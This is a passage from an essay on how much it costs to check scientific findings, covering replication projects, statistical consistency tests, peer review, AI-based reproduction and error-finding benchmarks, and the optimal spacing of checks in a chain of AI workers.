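One published comparison suggests that replication is much cheaper than original research. IFP's *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025) estimates that a typical grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) provides $2.4 million and produces about eight papers, or $300,000 per paper. It raises the cancer project's figure to $75,000 to allow for the missing costs, which is a quarter of the NIH figure (r = 0.25).

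However, the $75,000 pays for repeating a few selected experiments, while the $300,000 pays for everything in the original paper and the failed attempts left out of it. At $75,000 for each of 29 papers, the project's 50 completed experiments cost $43,500 each. An original paper with seven experiments would have cost about the same per experiment ($300,000/7 ≈ $43,000), while one with 20 would have cost $15,000 per experiment, which makes r 2.9. Prominent cancer papers often contain more than seven experiments, so r for a single experiment is probably above 1. This estimate is rough because the experiments in a paper differ greatly in cost and the NIH average covers many fields.

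A replication can also be cheaper than the original study because the original team has already found a question worth asking and a method that seems to work. If the method works for the second team too, they can repeat only the decisive experiment and skip the failed attempts that came before it.

### Psychology, Brazil and SCORE

Large replication projects have found low success rates in several fields.

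| Project | Replications completed | Success rate | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 100 studies | 36% of the 97 with significant originals | 2011–2015 |
| Cancer biology | 50 experiments | 46% of 112 effects, by most of five criteria | 2013–2021 |
| Brazil (first results) | 47 experiments with valid data | 15–45%, depending on the criterion | 2019–2025 |
| SCORE | 274 claims from 164 papers | 49% of papers | 2019–2026 |

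The Reproducibility Project: Psychology relied largely on researchers who volunteered their time, so its cash cost would be a poor measure of the work involved. Its 36% success rate, cited in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence* (2026), is the share of replications that found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The cancer project's results, reported in Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, cover more effects than experiments because a single experiment can test several effects.

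Researchers in industry had reported worse figures for cancer biology. Errington, Iorns and colleagues (2014), in *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research*, cite success rates of 11% and 25% for replication attempts at the drug companies Amgen and Bayer. Neither company released its data or said which findings it had tested, so outsiders could not verify these rates.

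The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative randomly sampled the country's biomedical papers and asked three laboratories to repeat each of 60 experiments. The experiments used three common methods, including a test of anxiety in which rodents explore a raised maze. In *The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative* (2019), Amaral, Neves and colleagues promised results in 2021, but the first results appeared in April 2025.

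*How replicable is biomedical science in Brazil?*, published in eLife, reports a total budget of about $208,000. By the coordinators' first count, the laboratories produced data for 143 replications, of which 97 were valid. That is about $1,450 per attempt and $2,140 per valid replication, far less than in the cancer project. The methods were simpler, but the budget also can't have covered much of the labour, since it comes to about $3,700 for each of the 56 laboratories that finished.

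SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, set out to build software that could predict which findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up, and it needed replications to test the predictions. It grew to include 865 researchers, according to The New York Times (2026). The Center for Open Science's *Can machines determine the credibility of research claims?* (2019) reports that DARPA's award to one of the main participants was potentially worth more than $7.6 million. That award paid for much besides replications, so it can't be used to calculate the cost of each one.

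In the median SCORE paper, the original study had 206 subjects and the replication 545, or 2.6 times as many. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects of the original size. For a true correlation of 0.10, though, 545 subjects give only about 65% power, so some of the failed replications may have missed real effects that are much smaller than the originals suggested. Reaching 80% power for an effect that small would take nearly 800 subjects.

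The 49% also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria to the results and got success rates between 29% and 75%. The highest rate came from pooling the original and new data, which favours success because every original result was positive.

SCORE chose its pool of eligible papers largely at random, but a paper's findings could be replicated only if a team had the money, time and skills to do it. Findings that are very expensive to repeat are therefore probably underrepresented, and nobody knows whether they replicate more or less often than the rest. For 66 of the 164 papers, the teams didn't collect new data but used existing data that the original researchers hadn't, such as a different survey.

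### What one replication tells us

Suppose that half of the findings in a field are true, and a team repeats the experiment behind one of them. If the finding is false, the replication has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the original direction. Its recall, the share of false findings that fail to replicate, is therefore 97.5%. Its false alarm rate, the share of true findings that fail to replicate, depends on the replication's size and quality.

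If the replication has 90% power, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the finding is true after a success as

(0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.025) = 97%.

After a failure it is

(0.5 × 0.1)/(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.975) = 9%.

Now suppose that 30% of replications go wrong unnoticed, for example because the cells are in poor condition, and that these replications detect a true effect no more often than a false one. In the Brazilian project, about a third of the replications were invalid, although a committee caught them. The last row of the table covers the earlier case in which a team uses the original 63 subjects per group but the true effect is half the published size.

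| Replication | False alarm rate | Finding is true after a success | Finding is true after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% power, no mistakes | 10% | 97% | 9% |
| 90% power, 30% go wrong unnoticed | 36% | 96% | 27% |
| Original sample size, effect half as large | 71% | 92% | 42% |

A successful replication is strong evidence for the finding in all three cases, but a failure of the small replication hardly changes the odds that the finding is true, because most true findings would have failed too. A team that saves money by using the original sample size may therefore learn very little.

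A successful replication shows that the effect recurs, but the explanation for it can still be wrong. If a drug slows tumours in mice only because the mice eat less and lose weight, the tumours will grow more slowly every time someone repeats the experiment, but the claim that the drug attacks cancer cells will still be false. Testing that claim takes a different experiment, perhaps one in which untreated mice get equally little food.

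### The experimenters' regress

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing, but Weber could reply that their detectors weren't good enough. Collins, who interviewed many of those involved, called this problem the experimenters' regress. To know whether a detector works, physicists need to know whether it should be detecting waves, and to know that, they need a detector that works. The builders of TEA lasers didn't have this problem, because they could check that a laser worked by seeing whether it burned through concrete.

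Similar disputes still happen. Archaeologists had dated a camp at Monte Verde in Chile to about 14,500 years ago, which made it important evidence for when people reached the Americas. In March 2026, almost 50 years after the discovery, an independent team put the date between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago. The New York Times reports that the original researchers dispute the new finding.

In the cancer project, reviewers had approved a plan to test a drug on lines of sarcoma cells, some of which differed from those in the original study. When the replication found no significant effect, reviewers argued that the different cells might be the reason. They also questioned the timing of one experiment, although it matched the timing in the original study. They wanted the result labelled "inconclusive", and the replication team refused. The reviewers may have been right about the cells, but testing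 that would have required another experiment.

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied to Collins that scientists can often test an instrument independently of the disputed result. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and showed that the detectors registered them. They also found that Weber had reported matching signals from two detectors whose clocks were set to different time zones, so the "simultaneous" signals were about four hours apart. Biologists similarly include a drug already known to work. If that drug also has no effect, something is wrong with the replication. These controls add work, and they don't cover every fault.

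Agreeing on the protocol in advance also helps. In a Registered Report, the format the cancer project used, reviewers judge the plan before anyone has results, and the journal commits to publishing the results, whatever they are. People can still object afterwards, as the sarcoma case shows, but readers can see that they did not object beforehand.

Charles Ebersole and colleagues tested this approach in *Many Labs 5* (2020). They took ten replications from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology whose designs the original researchers had criticised beforehand. Only one of the ten had found a statistically significant effect. Experts reviewed and revised the protocols, and several laboratories then ran both versions. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised protocols and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. The faults that the original researchers had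 pointed out probably did not cause most of the failed replications.

Replicating a finding in several laboratories reduces the risk that one laboratory's mistake determines the conclusion. If 30% of replications go wrong unnoticed, as in the second row of the table, the finding has a 27% chance of being true after one failed replication, 12% after two and 5% after three. But three replications cost about three times as much as one, and the calculation assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If all three follow the same faulty protocol, the second and third replications add very little evidence.

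The Brazilian project had each laboratory fill the gaps in the published method itself, to avoid a shared fault. The results varied a lot between laboratories, even though none of them knew the original result. The coordinators attribute part of this to the technical difficulty of the work, and say they would now use five or six laboratories per experiment. The regress therefore seems to be a bigger problem in laboratory biology than in psychology, where a protocol may be little more than a questionnaire.

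### Which results are worth repeating

IFP compares the cost of a replication with the research money it would save by steering other scientists away from false findings. In its model, the saving depends on how many later papers will build on the finding and how likely the finding is to be wrong. The table's last column shows the return if the replication costs as much as the original paper instead of a quarter as much.

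| Citations expected over 15 years | Chance that the finding is wrong | Saving per dollar, r = 0.25 | Saving per dollar, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | $0.16 | $0.04 |
| 200 | 20% | $1.36 | $0.34 |
| 600 | 33% | $7.77 | $1.94 |

Replicating an ordinary paper would lose money even at the lower cost. IFP estimates that replication would be worth the money for about 9,000 of the 130,000 papers the NIH funds each year, at a total cost of $675 million, or 1.4% of the agency's budget. The model leaves out harm to patients, so it may undervalue replications of medical findings.

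The savings also depend on whether scientists pay attention to a failed replication. IFP assumes that such a failure eventually reduces citations of the original by about 35%. There is little sign of this in Langer's case, where the replication gathered 42 citations in four years while the original was still getting about 200 a year.

### Drug trials

Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare laboratory cancer research to a diagnostic machine that picks which treatments to test in patients. The cancer project's results suggest that it picks many treatments it shouldn't. Kane and Kimmelman point out that nobody knows how often it rejects treatments that would have worked, because few people test a treatment in patients after it fails in the laboratory.

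Clinical trials check the machine's recommendations, usually in three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose in a small number of people. Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 tests whether it works in hundreds or thousands of patients.

Joseph DiMasi and colleagues (2016) estimated from companies' confidential data that the three phases of clinical trials cost an average of $25 million, $59 million and $255 million for each drug that entered them. About 60% of the drugs that entered phase 1 went on to phase 2, and 21% reached phase 3. The expected cost of testing one candidate in people was therefore 25 + 0.6 × 59 + 0.21 × 255, or about $114 million. Since 12% won approval, companies spent close to $1 billion on trials for each approved drug. It took about eight years to get from the first trial to approval.

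Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, shows how AI changes the ratio. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug targets and to design the molecule. The company said in 2021 that getting from the search for a target to a candidate drug had taken 18 months and about $2.6 million. At $114 million for the trials, r would be about 44. By DiMasi's figures, discovery and laboratory testing used to cost about $51 million for each drug that reached phase 1, which gives an r of about 2. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because the $2.6 million leaves out the animal safety studies required before phase 1. Still, r has probably risen a great deal, because AI has reduced the cost of candidates much more than the cost of trials.

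The results of an early phase 2 trial of rentosertib appeared in June 2025, more than four years after Insilico announced the candidate. In the trial, 71 patients received a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. According to the sample-size formula, groups of 18 have 80% power only for very large effects, of about d = 0.93 or more. The trial was designed mainly to test safety, so confirming the benefit will take a bigger one.

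AI could still reduce the cost of trials per approved drug by proposing candidates that are more likely to pass. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1. Of these, 21 had succeeded, a much better rate than usual. In phase 2, where most drugs fail because they don't work well enough, 4 of 10 had succeeded, about the usual rate.

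## How much can be caught without repeating the experiment?

Repeating an experiment in the cancer biology project cost roughly $43,500, so most published findings will never be checked that way. Cheaper checks use the paper and, if the researchers have supplied them, the data and code. The cheapest need only the numbers printed in the paper.

### Numbers that can't be right

Suppose a paper reports that 23 people rated a film in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and that the average rating was 3.47. If the ratings add up to 79, the average is 3.43, and if they add up to 80, it is 3.48. No set of 23 ratings averages 3.47, so the paper contains a mistake. Nick Brown and James Heathers (2017) named this check the GRIM test, for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". They looked at 260 psychology articles, of which 71 had suitable numbers, and 36 of those had at least one impossible average.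 Nine teams shared their data, and Brown and Heathers confirmed at least one reporting error in every case.

The test takes seconds, but the share of errors it catches depends on the sample size. With 23 people, an average can end in only 23 of the 100 possible two-digit decimals, so the test catches a random typing error in the decimals 77% of the time. With 80 people it catches 20%, and with 100 or more it catches none. A small fault can also look like a larger one. If four of the 23 people skipped the question, the average could be 66/19 = 3.47, and the only mistake would be the reported sample size.

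A program called statcheck runs a similar check on p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Suppose a paper compares two groups of 20 people and reports a test statistic of t = 1.90 with p = 0.03. Statcheck recalculates p from t and the group sizes and gets 0.065, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The reported value would be right for a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. Michèle Nuijten and colleagues (2016) ran the program on more than 250,000 p-values in psychology papers. Half of the papers had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had an inconsistency that could change whether a result counted as significant.

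In a later comparison with hand checks, statcheck found at least 85% of the inconsistencies among the results it could read. It can read only results in the standard format of psychology journals. *Statistical reporting errors in economics* (2024) presents DORIS, a similar tool for economics, and suggests that serious reporting errors are less common where journals require authors to share data and code. None of these programs can check whether the researchers measured the right thing or chose a suitable test.

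### What peer reviewers find

To measure how many such problems peer reviewers find, Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) planted nine major errors in each of three medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The reviewers found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine on average, or about 30%, and training them made little difference. In a similar experiment by William Baxt and colleagues (1998), 68% of 203 reviewers did not notice that a paper's conclusions didn't follow from its results.

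Balazs Aczel and colleagues (2021) assumed six hours per review when they estimated the worldwide cost of reviewing. At $100 an hour, three reviews cost $1,800, which gives an r of 0.006 for a paper that cost $300,000 to produce. If each reviewer independently missed 70% of the errors, all three would miss 34% of them (0.7³), so together they would catch 66%. The real figure is probably lower, because errors that are hard for one reviewer to see tend to be hard for the others. Reviewers also seldom rerun the analysis, so they miss mistakes that show up only in the data or code.

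### Betting on replications

In a prediction market on replications, traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 70 cents means the traders put the chance at about 70%. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) ran markets on 44 of the studies in the Reproducibility Project: Psychology. The final price predicted the result correctly for 29 of the 41 replications that were complete by then (71%), counting a price above 50 cents as a prediction that the finding would replicate. That is only about 10 percentage points better than always predicting failure, which would have been right 61% of the time because only 16 of the 41 findings replicated.

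About 90 traders took part with $100 each, or roughly $200 per finding, not counting their time. Settling the bets also requires replications, but the organisers can save money by replicating a random tenth of the findings and cancelling the other bets. If a replication costs $5,000, this adds an average of $500 per finding. A low market price can help a funder decide which findings to replicate, but it doesn't show what is wrong with a study. Traders see little more than the paper, so, like reviewers, they can't see an error in the authors' spreadsheet.

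### Rerunning the analysis

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that the economies of countries with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, obtained their spreadsheet and saw that a formula had left out five countries. Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin (2013) recalculated the average and got 2.2% growth.

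Rerunning the original analysis on the original data, called computational reproduction, takes much more work than reading a paper if the code is badly documented. William Jacoby and colleagues (2017) reported that the American Journal of Political Science, which checks every quantitative paper before publication, needed about eight hours of labour per paper, or $800 at $100 an hour. Old code often doesn't run. When Ana Trisovic and colleagues (2022) ran more than 9,000 code files that researchers had deposited in a public archive, 74% stopped with an error, and 56% still did after some automatic cleaning.

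AI has made this practical for whole fields. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had an AI system rerun the code and data for 4,452 articles from the five top general economics journals. It flagged discrepancies with the published numbers in 3,460 of them (78%). By contrast, human teams working with Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2024) could reproduce more than 85% of 110 recent papers in economics and political science. The two figures are hard to compare because the AI system flagged an article for even one small mismatch in an appendix. It also found ways to speed up a calculation more than tenfold in 496 articles, which will make those articles faster to check again.

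Rerunning a paper's code won't reveal that it drops the wrong countries, because it will drop them again. Brodeur's teams also read the code, and found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers. Another way to find such errors is to write new code from the paper's description. Benjamin Kohler and colleagues had AI do this from the raw data for 48 social-science papers. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen 2026) quotes The Economist as saying that AI mistakes and problems in the original work caused roughly equal shares of the discrepancies, and that the original work's share was larger with better AI models. Someone therefore has to investigate a mismatch to find its cause, which adds to the cost of checking.

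### Trying other reasonable choices

The error in Reinhart and Rogoff's formula accounted for only 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points between the two averages. Most of the rest came from which years they included and how they weighted the countries. Reasonable researchers can disagree about choices like these.

Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for players with darker skin) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds). A reader who saw only one of these analyses could not have known how much the result depended on the team's choices.

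Hiring 29 teams is expensive, but a computer can run many alternative analyses once the data and code are in order. Five yes-or-no choices, such as whether to exclude outliers, make 32 possible analyses. Some of these can raise false alarms. If an effect is real and each analysis has a 90% chance of detecting it, about three of the 32 will miss it on average, and a critic who reports only those three can make a sound finding look fragile.

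Schwartz and colleagues also tested how much results depend on single observations. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing one unit from the data changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. An article may report hundreds of estimates, and one that is close to zero can easily double, so this doesn't mean that half of the articles are wrong.

In a few fields, new data arrive without anyone running an experiment. Financial markets, for example, keep producing prices. Schwartz and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Muravyev, who used AI to rebuild the main results of 1,328 finance articles and then re-estimated 1,005 of them on data from after the original period. That comes close to a replication but takes little more work than a rerun.

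### Machine learning, where the experiment is a program

Machine-learning research falls between these reanalyses and laboratory work. The experiment is a program, so anyone with the code, the data and enough computing power can run it again.

CORE-Bench, by Zachary Siegel and colleagues (2024), tests whether AI agents can do this. It has 270 tasks based on 90 papers from computer science, social science and medicine. In the hardest version, the agent gets the paper's code and data but no instructions for running them, and has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output. Grading takes almost no effort, because a program compares the answers with those from a successful run. The best agent scored 21% on the hardest tasks in 2024. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, declared it solved. Claude Opus 4.5, working in the coding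 tool Claude Code, had scored 78% by the automatic grader and 95% after people corrected the grader's mistakes. The grader had therefore wrongly marked about one in six of the agent's answers as incorrect.

Unlike the papers in CORE-Bench, many papers don't come with code that is known to run. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports that a US company had AI agents try to reproduce the papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, the agents reproduced 80% or more of the claims in only 8, and more than 40% in 34. Some code lacked essential files or relied on software that had since changed. Four papers depended on AI models that their owners had withdrawn, so nobody can rerun their experiments.

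If there is no usable code, the checker has to rebuild the experiment from the paper. *PaperBench* tests AI agents on this task, using 20 papers broken down into 8,316 requirements. In 2025 the best agent had a weighted score of 21%. Human researchers recruited for comparison scored 41% on three of the papers. Current agents are far more capable, so the 21% is mainly of historical interest. Grading an attempt costs about $66 even with an AI judge, which is more than in CORE-Bench.

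Computing can cost far more than grading. Suppose a team trained a model on 512 graphics processors for 30 days. At $2 per processor-hour, an exact rerun costs about $737,000, however good the code is. If the team needed five such runs to get its method working, r is 0.2. Repeating the training with different random starting values also tests whether the result recurs, which rerunning a survey analysis can't do, but each repeat costs the full amount.

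Checking a trained model takes much less work when the model has been released. One ICML paper advertised a method that trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In the released model, training had changed 6.31% of them. Finding this out required comparing two files, with no training.

### The 1,000 economics papers and CRED

From January to April 2026, the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich used AI to write 1,000 economics papers, each estimating the effect of some policy, such as a tax or a subsidy. Having a person review each paper once would have cost about $600,000 in total at the rate above, and might have missed most of the errors. So the project needed automatic verifiers and a way to find out whether they could be trusted.

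*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) presents a benchmark for how well AI models catch errors in research papers without repeating the experiment. It starts with a codebook called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which lists the types of error a paper can contain. In one example, a study claims to use US Census data and a particular kind of regression, and reports an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Each of those claims is true or false, and a good verifier should report every false one. The main test uses papers with a single error each, and a verifier's score is the share of these errors that it detects. By September 2026 the benchmark covered 80 configurations, each a combination of an AI model and its settings.

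| When | Best recall on papers with one error |
|---|---|
| Early 2025, first reasoning models | about 30% |
| February 2026 | about 83% |
| July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol | 99% |

Prices fell even faster. The lowest price for 50% recall fell about 90-fold in a year, halving roughly every eight weeks. The price of 20% recall fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Combining several models, mostly ones anyone can download, was often the cheapest way to reach a given recall.

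The 99% recall applies to papers that contain a single error of a type in the codebook. Recall fell when Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested papers with two errors, though that test did not yet include all the newest models. If recall were 80% for each of two errors in the same paper, the verifier would find both only about 64% of the time. This matters for the 1,000 papers because many of them probably contain several errors.

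The verifiers also gave each finding a confidence score, but the scores were poorly calibrated, so findings with 90% confidence were not right about 90% of the time. Good calibration would save a lot of labour. Suppose a scan of 1,000 papers produces 10,000 findings, and an expert needs ten minutes to judge each. Judging them all would take 1,667 hours and cost about $167,000. If the scores were reliable and only a fifth of the findings were doubtful, the expert could judge those for about $33,000 and rely on the scores for the rest.

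Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision, the share of reported errors that are real, by having an expert judge findings from Codex 5.5, an older model that had the best recall when they chose it. The 99% recall therefore has no matching precision figure, and a verifier can reach high recall by reporting many errors indiscriminately.

Without that figure, the scan of the 1,000 papers is hard to interpret. According to the passage Cowen quotes, the verifier found no paper free of errors and reported at least one severe error in 842, including some that invalidated the main result. Suppose a verifier checks for 60 kinds of severe error, each with an independent 3% chance of a false alarm on a sound paper. It would report a severe error in 1 − 0.97^60, or 84%, of sound papers. The real verifier was very likely better than that, and AI-written papers do contain serious errors, but we can't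 tell from the count alone whether the reported errors are real or false alarms.

The Economist and Refine, a company that sells AI checks of research, ran a similar exercise on 100 papers that the five top economics journals had accepted in 2026. The AI models flagged 4,158 issues, and after a human reviewer looked over the serious ones, about 10% of the papers had a grave error. Human economists probably make fewer severe errors than the AI system did, but the gap between 84% and 10% overstates the difference if part of it comes from the human reviewer, who could throw out false alarms.

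### An independent test with harder errors

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general AI models and two commercial review services. The first set of errors was too easy to find, so Litvak made harder ones, often by deleting something whose absence a careful reader would notice, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. The table includes Schroter's human reviewers for comparison, although they read different papers with different errors.

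| Checker | Share of planted errors found | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer | about 30% | $600 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% | $0.004 |
| Refine | 57% | about $50 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71% | $0.30 |
| All general models together | 91% | about $2 |
| All systems together | 93% | more than $50 |

Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, but different models missed different errors, so combining them caught many more. Adding the commercial services to all the general models caught two more errors. Refine's review of the ten papers cost about $500, so each additional error cost at least $250 to find, which is still cheap if either error would have misled a later study.

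The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. One was the deletion of a paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many measures and reported only the ones that worked, but no system raised this. This fits the earlier finding that models notice wrong entries in an answer key far more often than missing ones.

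The difference between 71% here and 99% on CRED comes partly from the models, since Litvak did not test Codex 5.6 Sol. But the same general models had caught Litvak's first set of errors too easily, so recall also depends heavily on which errors the tester plants. Some planted errors may not be errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which covers a similar benchmark across eight subject areas, examined 40 of its own planted errors and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors at all. The best system on that benchmark found 71.6%, according to Litvak.

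Errors that researchers made by accident may be harder to find than planted ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, a benchmark from 2025, used 91 real errors that had led to corrections or retractions, and the best model of the time found 21% of them. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), the economist Alexis Akira Toda tried several AI models on four published theory papers with known errors, including one that had gone unnoticed for more than 40 years in a paper by a Nobel laureate. Toda reports that the models reduced the work of checking a suspected flaw but did not locate the flaws without guidance. Four papers are a small sample, and models are improving quickly, but 99% recall on CRED may not carry over to mistakes that experts have overlooked for decades.

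### Who checks the checker's findings

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and 71 of them were enough to account for the planted errors it found. Nobody knows how many of the rest were right, because the original papers had faults of their own. If an author spends five minutes on each comment, the 51 comments on an average paper take more than four hours, or about $430 of the author's time. Counting that time, the 30-cent review costs not much less than a human one.

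*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes what can happen when nobody does this work before publication. A widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first concerned a paper on how the chemical make-up of galaxies changes over time, which says that its simulations match observations. Torrey thought this statement was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, and not an error. Durrett complains that experts ended up spending their time correcting the AI's mistakes. A few examples can't show what share of the 872 claims are false, but anyone who wanted to use the list would have to find out.

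An AI checker raises fewer false alarms when it looks for a narrower range of problems. The checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) looked only for objective mistakes in machine-learning papers, such as a wrong formula or a miscalculated number, and did not judge whether the work was important or new. Experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. The checker also proposed a correct fix for about three quarters of the mistakes, which makes them quicker to confirm. But a checker restricted in this way would not have raised the issue of possible unreported measures in Litvak.

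### Whether the data record what happened

A made-up dataset can pass all these checks, because the checks start from the data and methods that the researchers report.

In 2014 Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported in *Science* that a single conversation with a gay canvasser could change a voter's view of same-sex marriage for months, and their data supported this conclusion. When David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tried to run a similar study, far fewer people agreed to take part than LaCour had reported. They asked the survey company that had supposedly collected the data, and it had no record of the project. In 2015, with Peter Aronow, they also showed that the responses looked like those of an older survey with random noise added. *Science* retracted the paper.

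Asking the company took far less work than repeating the study and revealed something that recalculation could not have proved. Other fields have similar records, such as purchase orders for mice. When AI agents do the research, a record of every command can be saved automatically, and checkers may need it. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes an assessment of 135 AI-written papers that found integrity defects in 114 and showed the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

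Genuine data don't guarantee that an effect will recur, and an effect can be real even if the first report of it was invented. In 2016 Broockman and Kalla published a real experiment in which canvassers visited several hundred homes in Miami and talked with voters about transgender people. Follow-up surveys found that conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice for at least three months.

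## How does the cost of a check decide where checkpoints go in a chain of AI workers?

Suppose several AI workers take turns on a 100-hour project and make one silent error every 20 hours on average. Their chance of finishing without an error is e^(−5), or about 0.7%. If the only check comes at the end, and they start over each time it fails, they will need an average of 148 attempts. Checking more often avoids most of that repetition, but every check takes time.

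Operators of large computers face the same trade-off. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2017), in *Coping with silent errors in HPC applications*, point out that if each of a supercomputer's 100,000 nodes fails only once a century, some node will fail about every 9 hours. Some faults stop the machine, but others, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory, silently corrupt the result. Researchers have worked out how often to check for such errors, and much of their mathematics also applies to AI workers.

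### Finding the best spacing

A segment is the work between two checkpoints. Suppose a segment takes W hours and errors occur at a constant average rate of L per hour, so the chance that a segment contains no error is e^(−LW). At the end of each segment, someone runs a check that takes as much effort as V hours of work and is always correct. If the segment fails the check, the workers redo it from the last checkpoint.

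A segment then takes e^(LW) attempts on average, and each attempt costs W + V. Dividing by the W hours of useful work gives the cost per useful hour:

(1 + V/W)e^(LW).

Longer segments reduce the first factor, because they spread each check over more work. They increase the second, because a longer segment is more likely to fail and takes longer to redo. Setting the derivative to zero gives W² + VW = V/L, so the best spacing is

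W = (√(V² + 4V/L) − V)/2.

When LV is small, the best spacing is close to √(V/L). The overhead, or extra work per unit of useful work, is then roughly V/W for checking plus LW for redoing failed segments. At the best spacing these two parts are equal and add up to about 2√(LV). A check that takes four times as much work should therefore come half as often, and the overhead doubles.

The table uses the exact formula, with one error per 20 hours (L = 0.05).

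| Cost of one check | Best spacing | Cost per useful hour | Cost of a 100-hour project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 59 minutes | 1.10 hours | 110 hours |
| 1 hour | 4 hours | 1.53 hours | 153 hours |
| 20 hours | 12.4 hours | 4.86 hours | 486 hours |

When a check takes 20 hours, the workers spend more time checking than working, and 46% of segments still fail. Checking less often would reduce checking time but waste even more work. The approximation no longer holds at this check length. It gives an interval of 20 hours between checks, which would take 5.4 hours per useful hour.

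The square-root rule goes back to Young's 1974 paper, *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, which calculated how often a computer should save its work in case a job crashed. In Young's example, jobs on an IBM machine failed about every 15 hours and saving took 15 seconds, so the best interval was 21 minutes. Young's formula is √(2V/L), where V is the time a save takes and L is the crash rate. The 2 is there because a crash is obvious at once and happens halfway through a segment on average, so it wastes half a segment, whereas a silent error wastes the whole segment because the workers carry on until the check.

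*A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) extends Young's formula to machines that fail often. If saving takes 5 minutes, the best interval between saves is 117 minutes with one failure a day and 9.1 minutes with one every 15 minutes. In Daly's simulations, a simpler model like Young's worked well at the daily failure rate but failed completely at the higher one.

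Anne Benoit, Yves Robert and others later developed the version for silent errors. Aupy and colleagues include the time it takes to save the work and to restore it after a failed check. For AI workers, saving usually means copying some files, which takes almost no time. Restoring can take longer, because a new AI run has to read enough of the project to understand it. If that takes half an hour, it adds about 2% to the cost in the 1-hour check example.

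Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested the rule on an AI model, GPT-6 Astra. The model did a chain of 16 calculations with very large numbers, each using the previous answer, and got about 4.9% of the steps wrong. Without checks, 51 of 100 chains came out right. The researchers then had a program check the work and assigned a cost to each check. When a check cost the equivalent of 1, 4 or 16 steps, the best spacing they tested was 4, 8 or 16 steps respectively, as the formula had predicted. At the lowest check cost, a chain cost the equivalent of 24.2 steps, against a forecast of 24.4. That is 1.51 per useful step, almost the same as for the 1-hour check in the table, which has nearly the same error rate and relative cost.

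### When the check grows with the work

In the model so far, a check costs the same however much work it covers. This is roughly true of a test suite, which takes about as long to run after a day's programming as after an hour's. The cost ratio r is then V/W, so a manager can lower it by checking less often.

Repeating an experiment is different, because twice as many experiments take about twice as much work to repeat. If checking costs a fixed share r of the work, then V = rW, and the cost per useful hour becomes

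(1 + r)e^(LW).

Shorter segments always reduce this time, but no spacing brings it below 1 + r. The next table compares a check that always takes 1 hour with one that takes as long as the work it covers (r = 1), again with one error per 20 hours.

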